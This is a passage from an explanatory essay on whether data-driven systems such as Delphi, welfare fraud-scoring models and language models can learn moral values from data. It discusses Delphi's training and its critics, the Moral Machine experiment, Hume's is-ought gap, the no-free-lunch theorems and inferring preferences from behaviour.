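# What data-driven systems can and cannot know about values and context in moral and social decisions

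## What a data-driven system is asked to know

A data-driven system is a computer system whose developers fit its behaviour mainly to examples instead of writing rules for it. Such systems now influence morally important decisions. Courts consult statistical scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending when deciding bail, sentencing and parole. Employers use machine learning to filter job applications, and lenders and insurers have relied on statistics for decades. People also ask moral questions of chatbots, which run on language models, programs fitted to very large amounts of text. All these systems start from records of what people have written, chosen and decided. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such records can supply the values and the knowledge of circumstances that these decisions require.

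The tasks given to data-driven systems range from moral judgements to social decisions. A moral judgement evaluates an act. For example, somebody who has promised to help a friend move house is offered a well-paid shift on the same day, and asks a chatbot whether it is acceptable to break the promise. In a social decision, an institution distributes a burden or a good among people and then acts on the result. For example, a city welfare office with 1,000 applications for benefits must choose 100 to look closely at, because it doesn't have enough staff to do more. This choice determines who gets a visit from an inspector, even though it can look like a technical matter of sorting files.

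### Learning from examples

Programmers used to write the rules themselves. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, ran on an intricate set of hand-written instructions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) contrasts it with machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data. Programmers made the change because the rules for some tasks are too hard to write down. People can easily spot a cat in a photograph without being able to list rules for doing so from every angle and in every light. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, presents learning by example as the way around this difficulty.

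In supervised learning, the form that matters most for decisions about people, every example has a label, the recorded answer that the system has to predict. (Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabeled data, for instance payments unusual enough to suggest fraud.) For each past application, the welfare office has a row of recorded values, x, such as household size and declared income, and a label, y, which is 1 if staff sent the application on for investigation and 0 if they let it through. The model is a formula, f, that turns a row into a score between 0 and 1. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, set how much each value counts and whether it raises or lowers the score.

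Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. Fitting means changing the weights to shrink the total error over all past applications, for instance the sum of (f(x) − y)². If the model gives 0.9 to an application that staff let through, that application adds 0.81 to the sum. A score of 0.2 would add only 0.04. The procedure therefore changes the weights to lower that score, as far as the other applications allow. Once the sum stops falling, the developers freeze the weights and the model can score new applications.

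Careful developers also test the model on past applications that they kept out of the fitting, to catch a model that has fitted coincidences. A good result is evidence that the model will reproduce the labels on similar cases. But no term in the sum measures whether staff were right to send an application on, or why they did. A later chapter of the same textbook, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, gives the example of essay-marking software. A program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may match teachers' marks fairly well, since good writers tend to use such words, without checking whether the essay is coherent or true.

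What the model learns therefore depends on what the label stands for. Sometimes the label is a past human decision, as with the essay marks, and the model reproduces the habits of whoever made it. In other systems the label is an outcome, as when a lender forecasts repayment from the histories of earlier borrowers. Somebody still has to choose that outcome, and tends to choose one for which data are readily available, so the label is less objective than it looks. Police forces, for example, use arrests to measure crime because nobody can observe all crime. Arrests are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

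Amsterdam built a real version of the welfare office's model, called Smart Check. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the system used historical data and 15 data points to mark applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the result. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the code and data, explains that the city designed the model to replicate the first screening that staff already did. The model was therefore closer to copying human judgement than to forecasting an outcome. The city piloted it on live applications from April to July 2023 and concluded that it was still not fair and effective, according to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

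### Language models and post-training

A language model learns by adjusting its weights in the same way, but on a vastly larger scale and in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and the actual next one serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. Its weights reflect a great deal about what people call cruel, fair or shameful, along with whatever prejudice the texts carry.

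A base model is still a poor adviser. Given the question about the promise, it might continue with an answer, a joke or three more questions like it, since all of these occur in its training text. Post-training, the later training that shapes how the model answers, makes it usable. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on what human raters prefer. For mathematics and computer code, developers can use verifiable rewards instead, because a program can check whether the answer is correct or the code runs.

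The broken promise has no such answer key. Anything post-training adds to a model's moral answers has to come from people's ratings or from written principles. Somebody chose those raters or principles, and outsiders often cannot see how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and safeguard most of the advanced models. A researcher who finds that a chatbot condemns promise-breaking may be unable to tell whether it learned this from the large body of ordinary text or from a few thousand ratings.

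### What the records contain and what a decision needs

A good moral or social decision draws on what people actually say and do, what ought to be done, and the details of the particular case. Data provide much more information about some of these than about others.

The welfare office's records document past behaviour directly, so if the entries are accurate, the office can see how often staff forwarded applications from the self-employed or from families with four children. Statements about such frequencies are descriptive claims, which are about what is the case. "Most people disapprove of breaking a promise for money" is also descriptive, because it is about what people disapprove of, not whether they are right. Normative claims are about what ought to be done or valued, for example that the person should keep the promise, or that the office should not visit poor families on weak suspicion.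 As David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, descriptive premises alone do not entail a normative conclusion.

Everyday vocabulary makes descriptive and normative questions easy to confuse. Gabriel and Ghazavi explain that "value" in the philosophical sense means what ought to be promoted in the world, but they also quote a working definition from technology design on which a value is whatever is important to people in their lives. A survey can establish what is important to people without settling what ought to be promoted. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define the moral terms they used. Several papers claimed to do descriptive or applied ethics but presented models that judged new situations. Vida and colleagues object that such judgements are normative but are made from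 empirical data or without any normative justification.

The welfare office's data reflect what ought to be done only indirectly. Conscientious staff will have acted on some idea of what justifies an intrusion, but their decisions also reflect haste, habit and the budget at the time. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 50 of the 1,000 applications contain a serious error. If the office investigates the 100 with the highest scores, it finds 40 of the errors, and the other 60 investigations are fruitless. If it investigates 200, it finds 48, and 152 are fruitless. The office can calculate these figures from its data, but it cannot calculate whether finding eight more errors justifies 92 more fruitless investigations. Lighthouse Reports describes how officials may demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes during an investigation. Past decisions show which trade-off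 the office used to accept, but it may have been wrong to accept it.

People sometimes have moral reasons to set a good predictor aside, so accuracy does not close this gap. Younger defendants are more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason, because they consider young people less culpable. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use this example to warn against comparing judges and algorithms on prediction alone.

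Finally, a decision depends on the context of the particular case, such as the circumstances of one applicant or one promise. An application enters the model as a row of values, and a fact without a column has no effect on the score. If an unexplained deposit on a bank statement was a sister's contribution to a funeral, a caseworker who hears this can take it into account at once. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a certain person had none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was correct but misleading. That system applied rules that people had written, but a learned system has the same limit, since it too can use only what somebody recorded.

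A chatbot can take in more context than a form because its user can type in any circumstance that seems to matter, such as that the friend has found other help or that the shift will pay overdue rent. But it still depends on the user to mention these circumstances, and it gets only the user's side of the story.

### Rules written in and rules learned

Machine ethics, which tries to build moral considerations into machines, classifies designs by where their moral content comes from. Allen, Smit and Wallach set out the terms still in use in *Artificial Morality* (2005): top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

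In a top-down design, people write the principles in. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of such systems, notes that this approach assumes humans already know enough about the subject and only have to translate their knowledge into a program. For the promise, the program might contain a rule that one may break a promise only to prevent serious harm. For the benefits, it might flag every application in which the declared rent exceeds the declared income. One attraction is that engineers can check the result. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that they can use long-established methods for verifying programs that reason with explicit symbols. But the principles are hard to choose, and they leave gaps. Where a policy is vague, the programmer who codes it has to decide what it means, even though that is not a programmer's job.

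A bottom-up design fits the system to examples of moral judgement instead of giving it principles. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, this approach assumes that a machine can learn how to act if it receives enough correctly labelled data. For moral questions, much depends on what counts as a correct label. The best-known case is Delphi, a model that predicts whether people would find an action acceptable. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi's developers trained it on 1.7 million annotations. Bottom-up systems can handle complicated cases where a short list of rules fails, but they give no principle that would justify their answers. They also depend on human choices about whom to ask and which answers to discard.

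Hybrids combine the two approaches. A program may learn how good or bad different outcomes are and then apply an ethical theory to those figures, as *Specifying Agent Ethics* describes. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) instead sought to make the choice of principles less arbitrary in an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients. It asked members of the public which features of a patient are morally relevant and built those features into the design. A present-day chatbot is arguably a hybrid too if its developers wrote down principles for the post-training, although most of what it has learned came from text. The old distinction is still used for such models. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) places itself in the bottom-up tradition and tests whether three widely used models change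 their ratings of moral wrongness when users state who they are.

### The positions in dispute

The literature contains three main views. The first is that a system can learn moral judgement from data. The second is that no amount of data can settle values on its own. The third is that means outside the technology, such as law, appeal, public deliberation and professional judgement, must complement its design. Supporters of these views disagree on five questions: what the statistics of ordinary language carry besides meaning; whether developers can correct learned prejudice inside the system; whether good moral reasoning in text shows moral knowledge; whether the data include the facts that matter to a social decision; and whether human institutions supply what the data lack.

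## The case that moral judgement can be learned from data

People who hold that a system can learn moral judgement from data often begin with how people learn it. Children are told that it is unkind to laugh at somebody's drawing and that they should give back a toy they snatched. After enough corrections, they can judge cases nobody has discussed with them, and most of them never study a moral theory. Adults who have studied one still cannot derive from it whether ignoring a friend's phone call during working hours is rude. On this view, moral knowledge is like knowledge of a first language, which people speak fluently without being able to write down its grammar. A program that learns from examples might therefore succeed where one that follows written principles fails.

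Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, make this case for Delphi, the model they trained to predict people's moral judgements. Their main objection to written principles is that principles conflict. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying, but telling the truth may break the rule against hurting the people one loves, and there is no agreed formula for deciding between the two. They add that early AI programs built on hand-written logic could not handle the variety of real inputs. They also argue that collecting many people's views on simple, familiar cases relies less on the designers' own values than choosing principles to write into a machine, though they concede that they could not avoid value-laden choices altogether.

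There is also a practical argument. Jiang and colleagues think regulation and human supervision cannot fully keep up with the speed and scale of the AI systems already in use. If so, a system that acts among people needs a working grasp of common norms.

Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, base their approach on John Rawls's 1951 proposal for a "decision procedure for ethics". A philosopher would put many cases to many people and look for the principles that explain their answers. Rawls never carried this out, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a way of doing it at scale. Delphi follows the proposal only loosely, since Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent judges, people who are informed, reasonable and sympathetic. Delphi's developers used the judgements of online crowdworkers, who do small tasks for pay.

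### How Delphi learned

The training data, which the developers call the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine four existing datasets. Social Chemistry contributes by far the most, with 1.5 million items about everyday situations. Moral Stories adds 144,000 items set in short narratives, Social Bias Frames adds 28,000 about offensive posts, and ETHICS adds 21,000 clear-cut cases. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that much of the text describing the situations comes from Reddit. One important source is a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong.

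Software produced many of the 1.7 million judgements by rewording others, so people did not answer 1.7 million separate questions. For example, one rule of thumb was that it is kind to protect the feelings of others. The software reversed it to say that doing so is rude, then paired the original with agreement and the reversal with disagreement. The developers obtained 478,000 yes/no statements this way. They got about 1.2 million more items by combining actions with situations and intentions, turning statements into questions, and adding small irregularities of spelling and grammar.

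The developers started with T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, which further training on common-sense questions had turned into a model called Unicorn. The common-sense training matters because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. For example, one has to know about electricity to see why nobody should ask a child to touch a socket with a coin. The developers then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. For each description, the model had to produce a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

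The model is fitted in much the same way as the welfare office's model. According to Talat and colleagues, the training goal is probably to minimise the sum of −log p(j | s), where s is the description of a situation, j is the recorded judgement and p is the probability the model gives to that judgement. A recorded judgement adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1.

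### What the tests measured

Delphi was 92.8% accurate on 1,000 examples that its developers had kept out of training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Jiang and colleagues added in the journal article, scored 79.4% and 79.5%. They conclude that general models have limited moral sense and that developers need to teach it explicitly.

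The figures support a narrower conclusion because Delphi had trained on a huge number of items from the same source and in the same format as the test, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given no examples. Adding some examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 82.8%. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, and the full set raised this to 93.2% on a larger automatic test. Both results suggest that the models had already learned much of what they needed from ordinary text, and that the first examples mainly showed them what sort of answer the test required.

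More impressively, Delphi's answers change with small changes of circumstance. It returns "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing a bear to please a child. It rates mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay for somebody who lives in the middle of nowhere. The researchers wrote 259 situations with added circumstances like these. Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction as the participants' judgement, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right amount. This would be hard to do with a short list of rules, so the result supports learning from examples.

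### Failures and repairs

The developers put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it over four million queries. Visitors quickly found absurd answers. In an example from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors could also easily prompt racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms before asking anything.

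To measure prejudice more systematically, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted each statement Delphi disagreed with as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% overall but 6.07% for identities based on social and economic status, such as poor or homeless people. When they inserted "should" into the statements, the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

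The developers admit other weaknesses. Delphi returned "normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean. It was also unreliable on unlawful acts. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the developers said that Delphi struggled with cases such as running a red light when in a hurry, which they said is never excusable. Delphi also made errors that people rarely make when a question combined ideas in an unusual way, such as committing genocide if it creates jobs.

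They tried two repairs. For a version called Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about gender, race or other identities, and asked at least three crowdworkers to check each answer and correct it if they thought it was wrong. Training on these corrections lowered the error rate on the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The other repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written principles. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the program rephrases the description and splits it into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi classifies each version and each part. The program then adds verdicts from rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill". Because some verdicts contradict one another, a solver chooses which to keep. It gives a weight of 3 to Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and 1 to verdicts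 on its parts or from the rules, and it favours dropping at least one verdict from each contradictory pair. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the result. This method raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. It also lets a reader trace which verdicts produced the result.

### From the preprint to the journal

The description of the Delphi project changed more than its main result did. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) quotes the October 2021 text of the preprint, which called Delphi "the first unified model of descriptive ethics" and dismissed applying ethical theories to complex real situations as "arbitrary and simplistic". That text also described the data as representing diverse judgements, although the known annotators were mostly white and American.

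The developers then revised their preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). The 2022 version added the philosopher Regina Rini as an author, drew its theoretical framework from Rawls, and included a new section answering possible counterarguments. The abstract still presented Delphi as a model trained "to reason about descriptive ethical judgments", and the introduction reported that it predicted the correct judgement in 92.8% of cases.

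The 2025 article describes the same 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. The abstract now describes a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants, and the introduction specifies that these were mainly educated, white crowdworkers. The article also adds Delphi-Hybrid and the newer GPT models, and it states that Delphi is certainly not ready to serve as an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. With these changes, the article accepts part of what the critics had said about whose judgements the model predicts.

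### The Moral Machine experiment

The other large attempt to collect moral judgements covered one narrow subject but drew responses from most of the world. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on a website that showed visitors a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. Visitors had to choose whether the car stayed on course or swerved, with different characters dying in each case. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of characters, their age, sex and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. By comparing choices across many scenarios, the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected visitors' decisions.

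"The Moral Machine Experiment" reports 39.6 million decisions, collected through a website from people in 233 countries and territories, about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Three preferences were strong worldwide: people tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied across three broad groups of countries, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which includes Japan and Taiwan, and stronger in the Southern group, which includes much of Latin America. Visitors to the website chose to take part, so the answers do not come from a representative sample of any country.

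Supporters of learning from data can point to the shared preferences. Jiang and colleagues similarly cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that found important similarities between societies' moral systems, and they infer that developers may be able to teach machines this common ground. But a car maker would still have to decide what to do about the differences. For example, the experiment found that people in Japan and Colombia weigh age differently, but it could not establish whether a car should weigh age at all.

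### The critique and the replies

Talat and colleagues published their first critique a month after the preprint and widened it in 2022 to cover any model that outputs moral judgements about text. They regard the project as a category error, meaning that it treats morality as a kind of thing it is not. They contrast it with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, which anyone could check by weighing the ox, but there is no such measurement for checking the answer to a moral question.

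The Delphi team replies that the model predicts what people judge and does not prescribe a moral truth. They published the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing the judgements in it. This answers the objection as it applies to the test, because a prediction can be checked against what a crowdworker said. It does not justify everything the team concludes from the test. If 92.8% measures only agreement with certain crowdworkers, then GPT-4's lower score shows that it predicts those crowdworkers less well, which is weak evidence that it lacks moral sense.

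Another objection is that the judgements lack context. A line of text such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is acting, where and with what history. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. They also object that the data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you are Mormon, which is a religious rule.

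Delphi's developers can defend its handling of context by pointing to the bear and lawn examples, where added details changed the answers in the right direction. This is a good reply when someone has typed in the details, but Delphi could not ask for missing ones and gave a verdict without them. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixing of norms by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between moral rules and social conventions. That may excuse including library manners, but it doesn't cover a soy allergy, which is neither a moral rule nor a convention.

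Talat and colleagues also object that a model of this kind treats the average view as the correct one. They note that a majority in some parts of Europe is hostile to Roma people, and a model trained on that majority's judgements could inherit the hostility. Earlier majorities accepted slavery and condemned homosexuality. These views changed because people argued against them, and fitting a model to existing judgements involves no such argument. The critics call the result "populism without democracy" because it appeals to a majority that never had a chance to debate or vote.

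Here the Delphi team largely agrees. Rawls himself came to think that ethics has to let principles of justice overrule common judgements, and also let common judgements lead people to revise the principles. Jiang and colleagues offer Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid as early steps towards this. They had claimed that learning from examples spares researchers from relying on their own values, but each repair gives up some of that advantage. For Delphi+ they had to decide which queries needed more data, and for Delphi-Hybrid they chose Gert's principles, though they insisted that the choice was only a demonstration. They had to know that a pattern was a prejudice before they could correct it, and they could not have learned this from the original data.

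The 2025 article's direct response to Talat and colleagues is brief and partly misses their argument. It groups them with critics who stress how individual and personal morality is, and answers that societies agree on a good deal. Talat and colleagues had argued almost the reverse, that ethics is a social process which depends on public disagreement. Evidence of widespread agreement weakens the claim that there is nothing general to learn, but it does not show that a model can replace the debate through which people change what they agree on.

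The last objection concerns accountability. A crowdworker can answer for a judgement, but once a developer has trained a model on over a million judgements, no crowdworker controls or even knows about its verdicts. The model cannot answer for them either, so someone harmed by a verdict may not know whom to challenge. The Delphi team has published its code, models and data, warns against using Delphi as an authority, and calls for continuous engagement with people from many cultures. Delphi-Hybrid also makes it easier to see which rule or prediction swayed a result. These measures help researchers inspect the model, but they do not settle who must answer when an organisation acts on its output, and a research team could hardly settle that alone.

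### Whether the model only describes

Most of the replies depend on the claim that Delphi is descriptive. Talat and colleagues reject it because they hold that a moral judgement is a statement about how things ought to be, so any program that outputs such judgements is normative. This seems too strong as a general rule. An anthropologist who reports that a village condemns divorce is not condemning divorce, and a sociologist could likewise use Delphi's outputs as estimates of what a group of American crowdworkers would say. Delphi's wording makes this harder, because it returns "it's wrong" and leaves out whose opinion it is predicting.

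The claim becomes even harder to defend when the output guides an action. Jiang and colleagues steered a story-writing program by using Delphi's scores to pick the most morally positive of several sentences the program proposed. Other researchers used Delphi to keep software agents in text-based games from taking harmful actions. These uses turn an estimate of what crowdworkers approve of into a rule about what the program should do. That step requires the further premise that the program ought to do what these crowdworkers would approve of, which no item in the Norm Bank supports.

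The human-rights test shows the same difficulty inside the project. As a description of the world, "homeless people have the right to own property" might be doubtful in some places. A model that accurately predicts the answers of prejudiced annotators should also reproduce their prejudice. The researchers still counted every disagreement with such statements as an error, because they assumed that all people should have these rights. That assumption is good but normative, and they used it to judge and then retrain a model that was meant to be descriptive.

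A defender of Delphi can accept all this and still argue for using it. A story program without Delphi also selects sentences, by criteria that nobody chose for moral reasons, and human readers rated the Delphi-guided stories as having better moral implications. Someone who deploys such a model could state the missing premise openly and defend it for a limited purpose. What most crowdworkers find acceptable may be a reasonable standard for filtering stories, though it would be a poor one for deciding who loses a benefit. Talat and colleagues prefer to do without the moral model. They compare AI safety with seat belts, which protect passengers without any grasp of ethics, and argue that developers can similarly build in safeguards against known harms. This works best where developers can name the harms in advance, but supporters of learning from examples began with the many ordinary cases in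 which nobody can.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard questionnaires on moral attitudes to find out whether it had learned consistent principles from its separate examples. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to reflect the moral principles associated with the demographic groups that had annotated the examples. This is evidence that a model can learn moral principles from examples, because nobody had explicitly written those principles into the training data. It also suggests that Delphi learned the morality of particular groups rather than common sense in general, and Fraser and her colleagues questioned whether a model should mirror one set of groups in this way.

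People now consult general language models on moral questions more than purpose-built systems like Delphi. However, the Norm Bank comparison, which includes no model later than GPT-4, does not show that general models predict crowdworkers' judgements better than Delphi does. Developers of general models face the same choice of whose judgements to learn from, but they now make it through the vast amounts of text they train on and the ratings and principles they use in post-training.

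## The case that data alone cannot settle values

Delphi's developers had to decide whose judgements the model should learn from, and they had to recognise a prejudice before they could train it away. People who think data alone cannot settle values argue that every system that learns from examples depends on decisions like these, however many examples it has. Their arguments come from moral philosophy, the mathematics of learning and voting theory, and some prove much more than others.

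### Hume's argument

The oldest argument is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume takes wilful murder, an act that everyone calls vicious, and looks for the fact that makes it so. He finds motives, intentions and passions, but no further fact that he could call the vice until he turns to his own reaction and finds a feeling of disapproval. He then complains that other moralists describe God or human affairs in sentences with "is" and slip without warning into sentences with "ought". Since "ought" expresses something new, he thinks they should explain how they deduced it from sentences that did not contain it.

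If a survey shows that most residents approve of the welfare office's investigations, the office still needs a further premise, such as "the office ought to do what most residents approve of", to justify its next investigation. A second survey might find that most residents accept this premise too, but that would only be another fact about what residents accept.

Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, argued in 2025 that developers cannot avoid the problem by training a model on texts that already contain "ought", such as legal codes and works of moral philosophy. A language model learns from such texts which moral statements people make and in what contexts, and the statements conflict. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a lie that does more good than harm is permissible. If developers include both sides, the model has no basis in the texts for preferring one.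 Developers who pick only texts that agree with one another have chosen the model's ethics themselves.

An obvious reply is that children also start from what other people say and do, so if Hume's gap kept programs from learning morality, it would keep children from learning it too. Hume's answer for children was that moral distinctions come from feelings, which nobody has to deduce. But a similar answer works for programs, because developers can also give a program a starting point that it does not have to deduce.

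*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) argues that a system that learns only from data is right by luck, when the data happen to be good. Olson's cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, picked up their abuse and had to be taken down the same day. Olson would add a few very general moral principles, such as one against harming others. To test the system, Olson would train it a second time with the verdicts reversed. Its answers about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, should change, while its answers about harm should stay the same. Olson takes seriously the objection that these principles also come from whoever encodes them.

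Some philosophers reject Hume's conclusion. In 1964 John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from the fact that a man had said "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars". Searle argued that by saying this the man placed himself under an obligation, so he ought to pay. If Searle was right, a record that somebody promised to help a friend move would by itself imply that the person ought to help. Critics reply that the derivation works only with an unstated premise, that people ought to keep their promises.

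Moral naturalists, who hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, object more broadly. They argue that wrongness might consist in certain effects on human well-being, much as heat consists in the motion of molecules. Physicists discovered the nature of heat from evidence, though nobody could have deduced it from the meaning of the word. On this view, Hume found a limit on deduction, and evidence can still bear on moral questions. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, answers that people who believe in objective moral facts disagree radically about what those facts are. Developers would also need a way to tell whether their data tracked the moral facts or only a biased sample of behaviour. Spizzirri grants that learning values would then be a problem of estimation, and that nobody knows how hard it would be.

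The naturalists have a good case against the strong reading of Hume, on which no evidence could ever support a moral conclusion. A weaker reading survives, on which data alone cannot settle a moral question. A naturalist who believes that wrongness consists in harm to well-being still has to add that belief when drawing moral conclusions from the welfare office's records, because the records do not contain it.

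### No free lunch

Rivelli's Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle combines Hume's argument with two others, one from the no-free-lunch theorems about machine learning and one from the difficulty of applying a norm. He holds that any one of the three is enough to show that people have to choose part of a system's ethics.

The theorems rest on underdetermination, which occurs when several incompatible accounts fit the same data equally well. Suppose only two facts matter to whether someone may break a promise to help a friend move in order to work a shift: whether the friend has found other help, and whether the person needs the shift to pay the rent. There are then four possible situations, two of which are labelled in the training data. Breaking the promise is labelled wrong if the friend has no other help and the person can pay the rent without the shift, and acceptable if the friend has other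 help and the person needs the shift to pay the rent.

At least three rules fit both labels. The first excuses the person whenever the friend has other help, the second whenever the rent is at stake, and the third only when both are true. The rules disagree about the two unlabelled situations, and the correct answers to those could turn out in four ways. The table shows how many of the two answers each rule gets right in each case.

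| Friend has help, rent is safe | Friend has no help, rent at stake | "Other help" rule | "Rent" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| wrong | acceptable | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| acceptable | wrong | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| acceptable | acceptable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Each rule averages one correct answer out of two, the same as tossing a coin. The general theorem extends this to any number of situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain that if the data leave some cases out, every learning method gets half of the unseen cases wrong when averaged equally over every possible labelling. This is true even of methods that predict the opposite of the pattern they find.

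Rivelli cites a different theorem, from a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready on optimisation, the search for the best of many candidates, such as the shortest delivery route. The paper does not deal with supervised learning, which means generalising from labelled examples to new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish the two sets of results, and so does Wolpert's own *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), which calls the theorems for supervised learning even more striking in some ways. Rivelli could correct the slip by citing those theorems instead.

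The average over all labellings is harder to defend. It treats each row of the table as equally likely, so the next case is always fifty-fifty, however many examples one has seen, and learning is impossible by definition. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, are well suited to it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly argues that if the world has some structure, learning provably works when one follows Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest theory that fits.

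Sterkenburg and Grünwald also reject averaging evenly over all possible situations, but they keep a weaker result that does not need it. Any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. Each method must therefore have an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lead it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. They add that many standard methods explicitly take two inputs, the data and a model that states the assumptions. One can then justify the method relative to the model and argue about the model separately.

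In the promise example, the assumption that the world has structure gives no reason to prefer either the "other help" rule or the "rent" rule. They are equally simple, and they reflect different views of what excuses a broken promise. A third labelled case would decide between them, but twenty yes-or-no facts already make over a million possible situations, and developers can never label more than a small fraction of those.

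But the theorem applies equally to recognising cats in photographs, which programs have learned to do very well, so it does not reveal a special problem with values. A cat-recognition program can be tested on new photographs, while moral answers, as Delphi's critics pointed out, have no such independent check. Collecting more human judgements about promises only raises Hume's question again. The no-free-lunch part of Rivelli's principle therefore relies mostly on Hume when it is applied to morality.

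Rivelli's example has the same weakness. A hospital must choose the probability of high risk at which a program raises an alarm about a patient. This is clearly a moral choice, like the welfare office's choice of how many applications to investigate, but we do not need a theorem about learning to see that.

The remaining part of the principle concerns what Bryan Sisk and colleagues, who work in medical ethics, call the "ought–is" problem. A hospital may accept that it should respect patients' wishes and still have to work out how to do so on a particular ward at night. Rivelli argues that this takes trial and error and the views of those affected, so people must take part. He admits that this is his weakest argument, because a system that keeps learning from its surroundings might partly overcome the difficulty.

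Rivelli counts almost any human involvement, even the choice of training texts, as confirming his principle. This makes the principle easy to accept but of little help in working out how well a system would judge once people had made their choices.

### From behaviour to preferences

A more precise argument comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and infers what they are trying to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, because people do not always act in their own interests.

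A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each possible action a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wishes into behaviour, with whatever biases and mistakes the person is prone to. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

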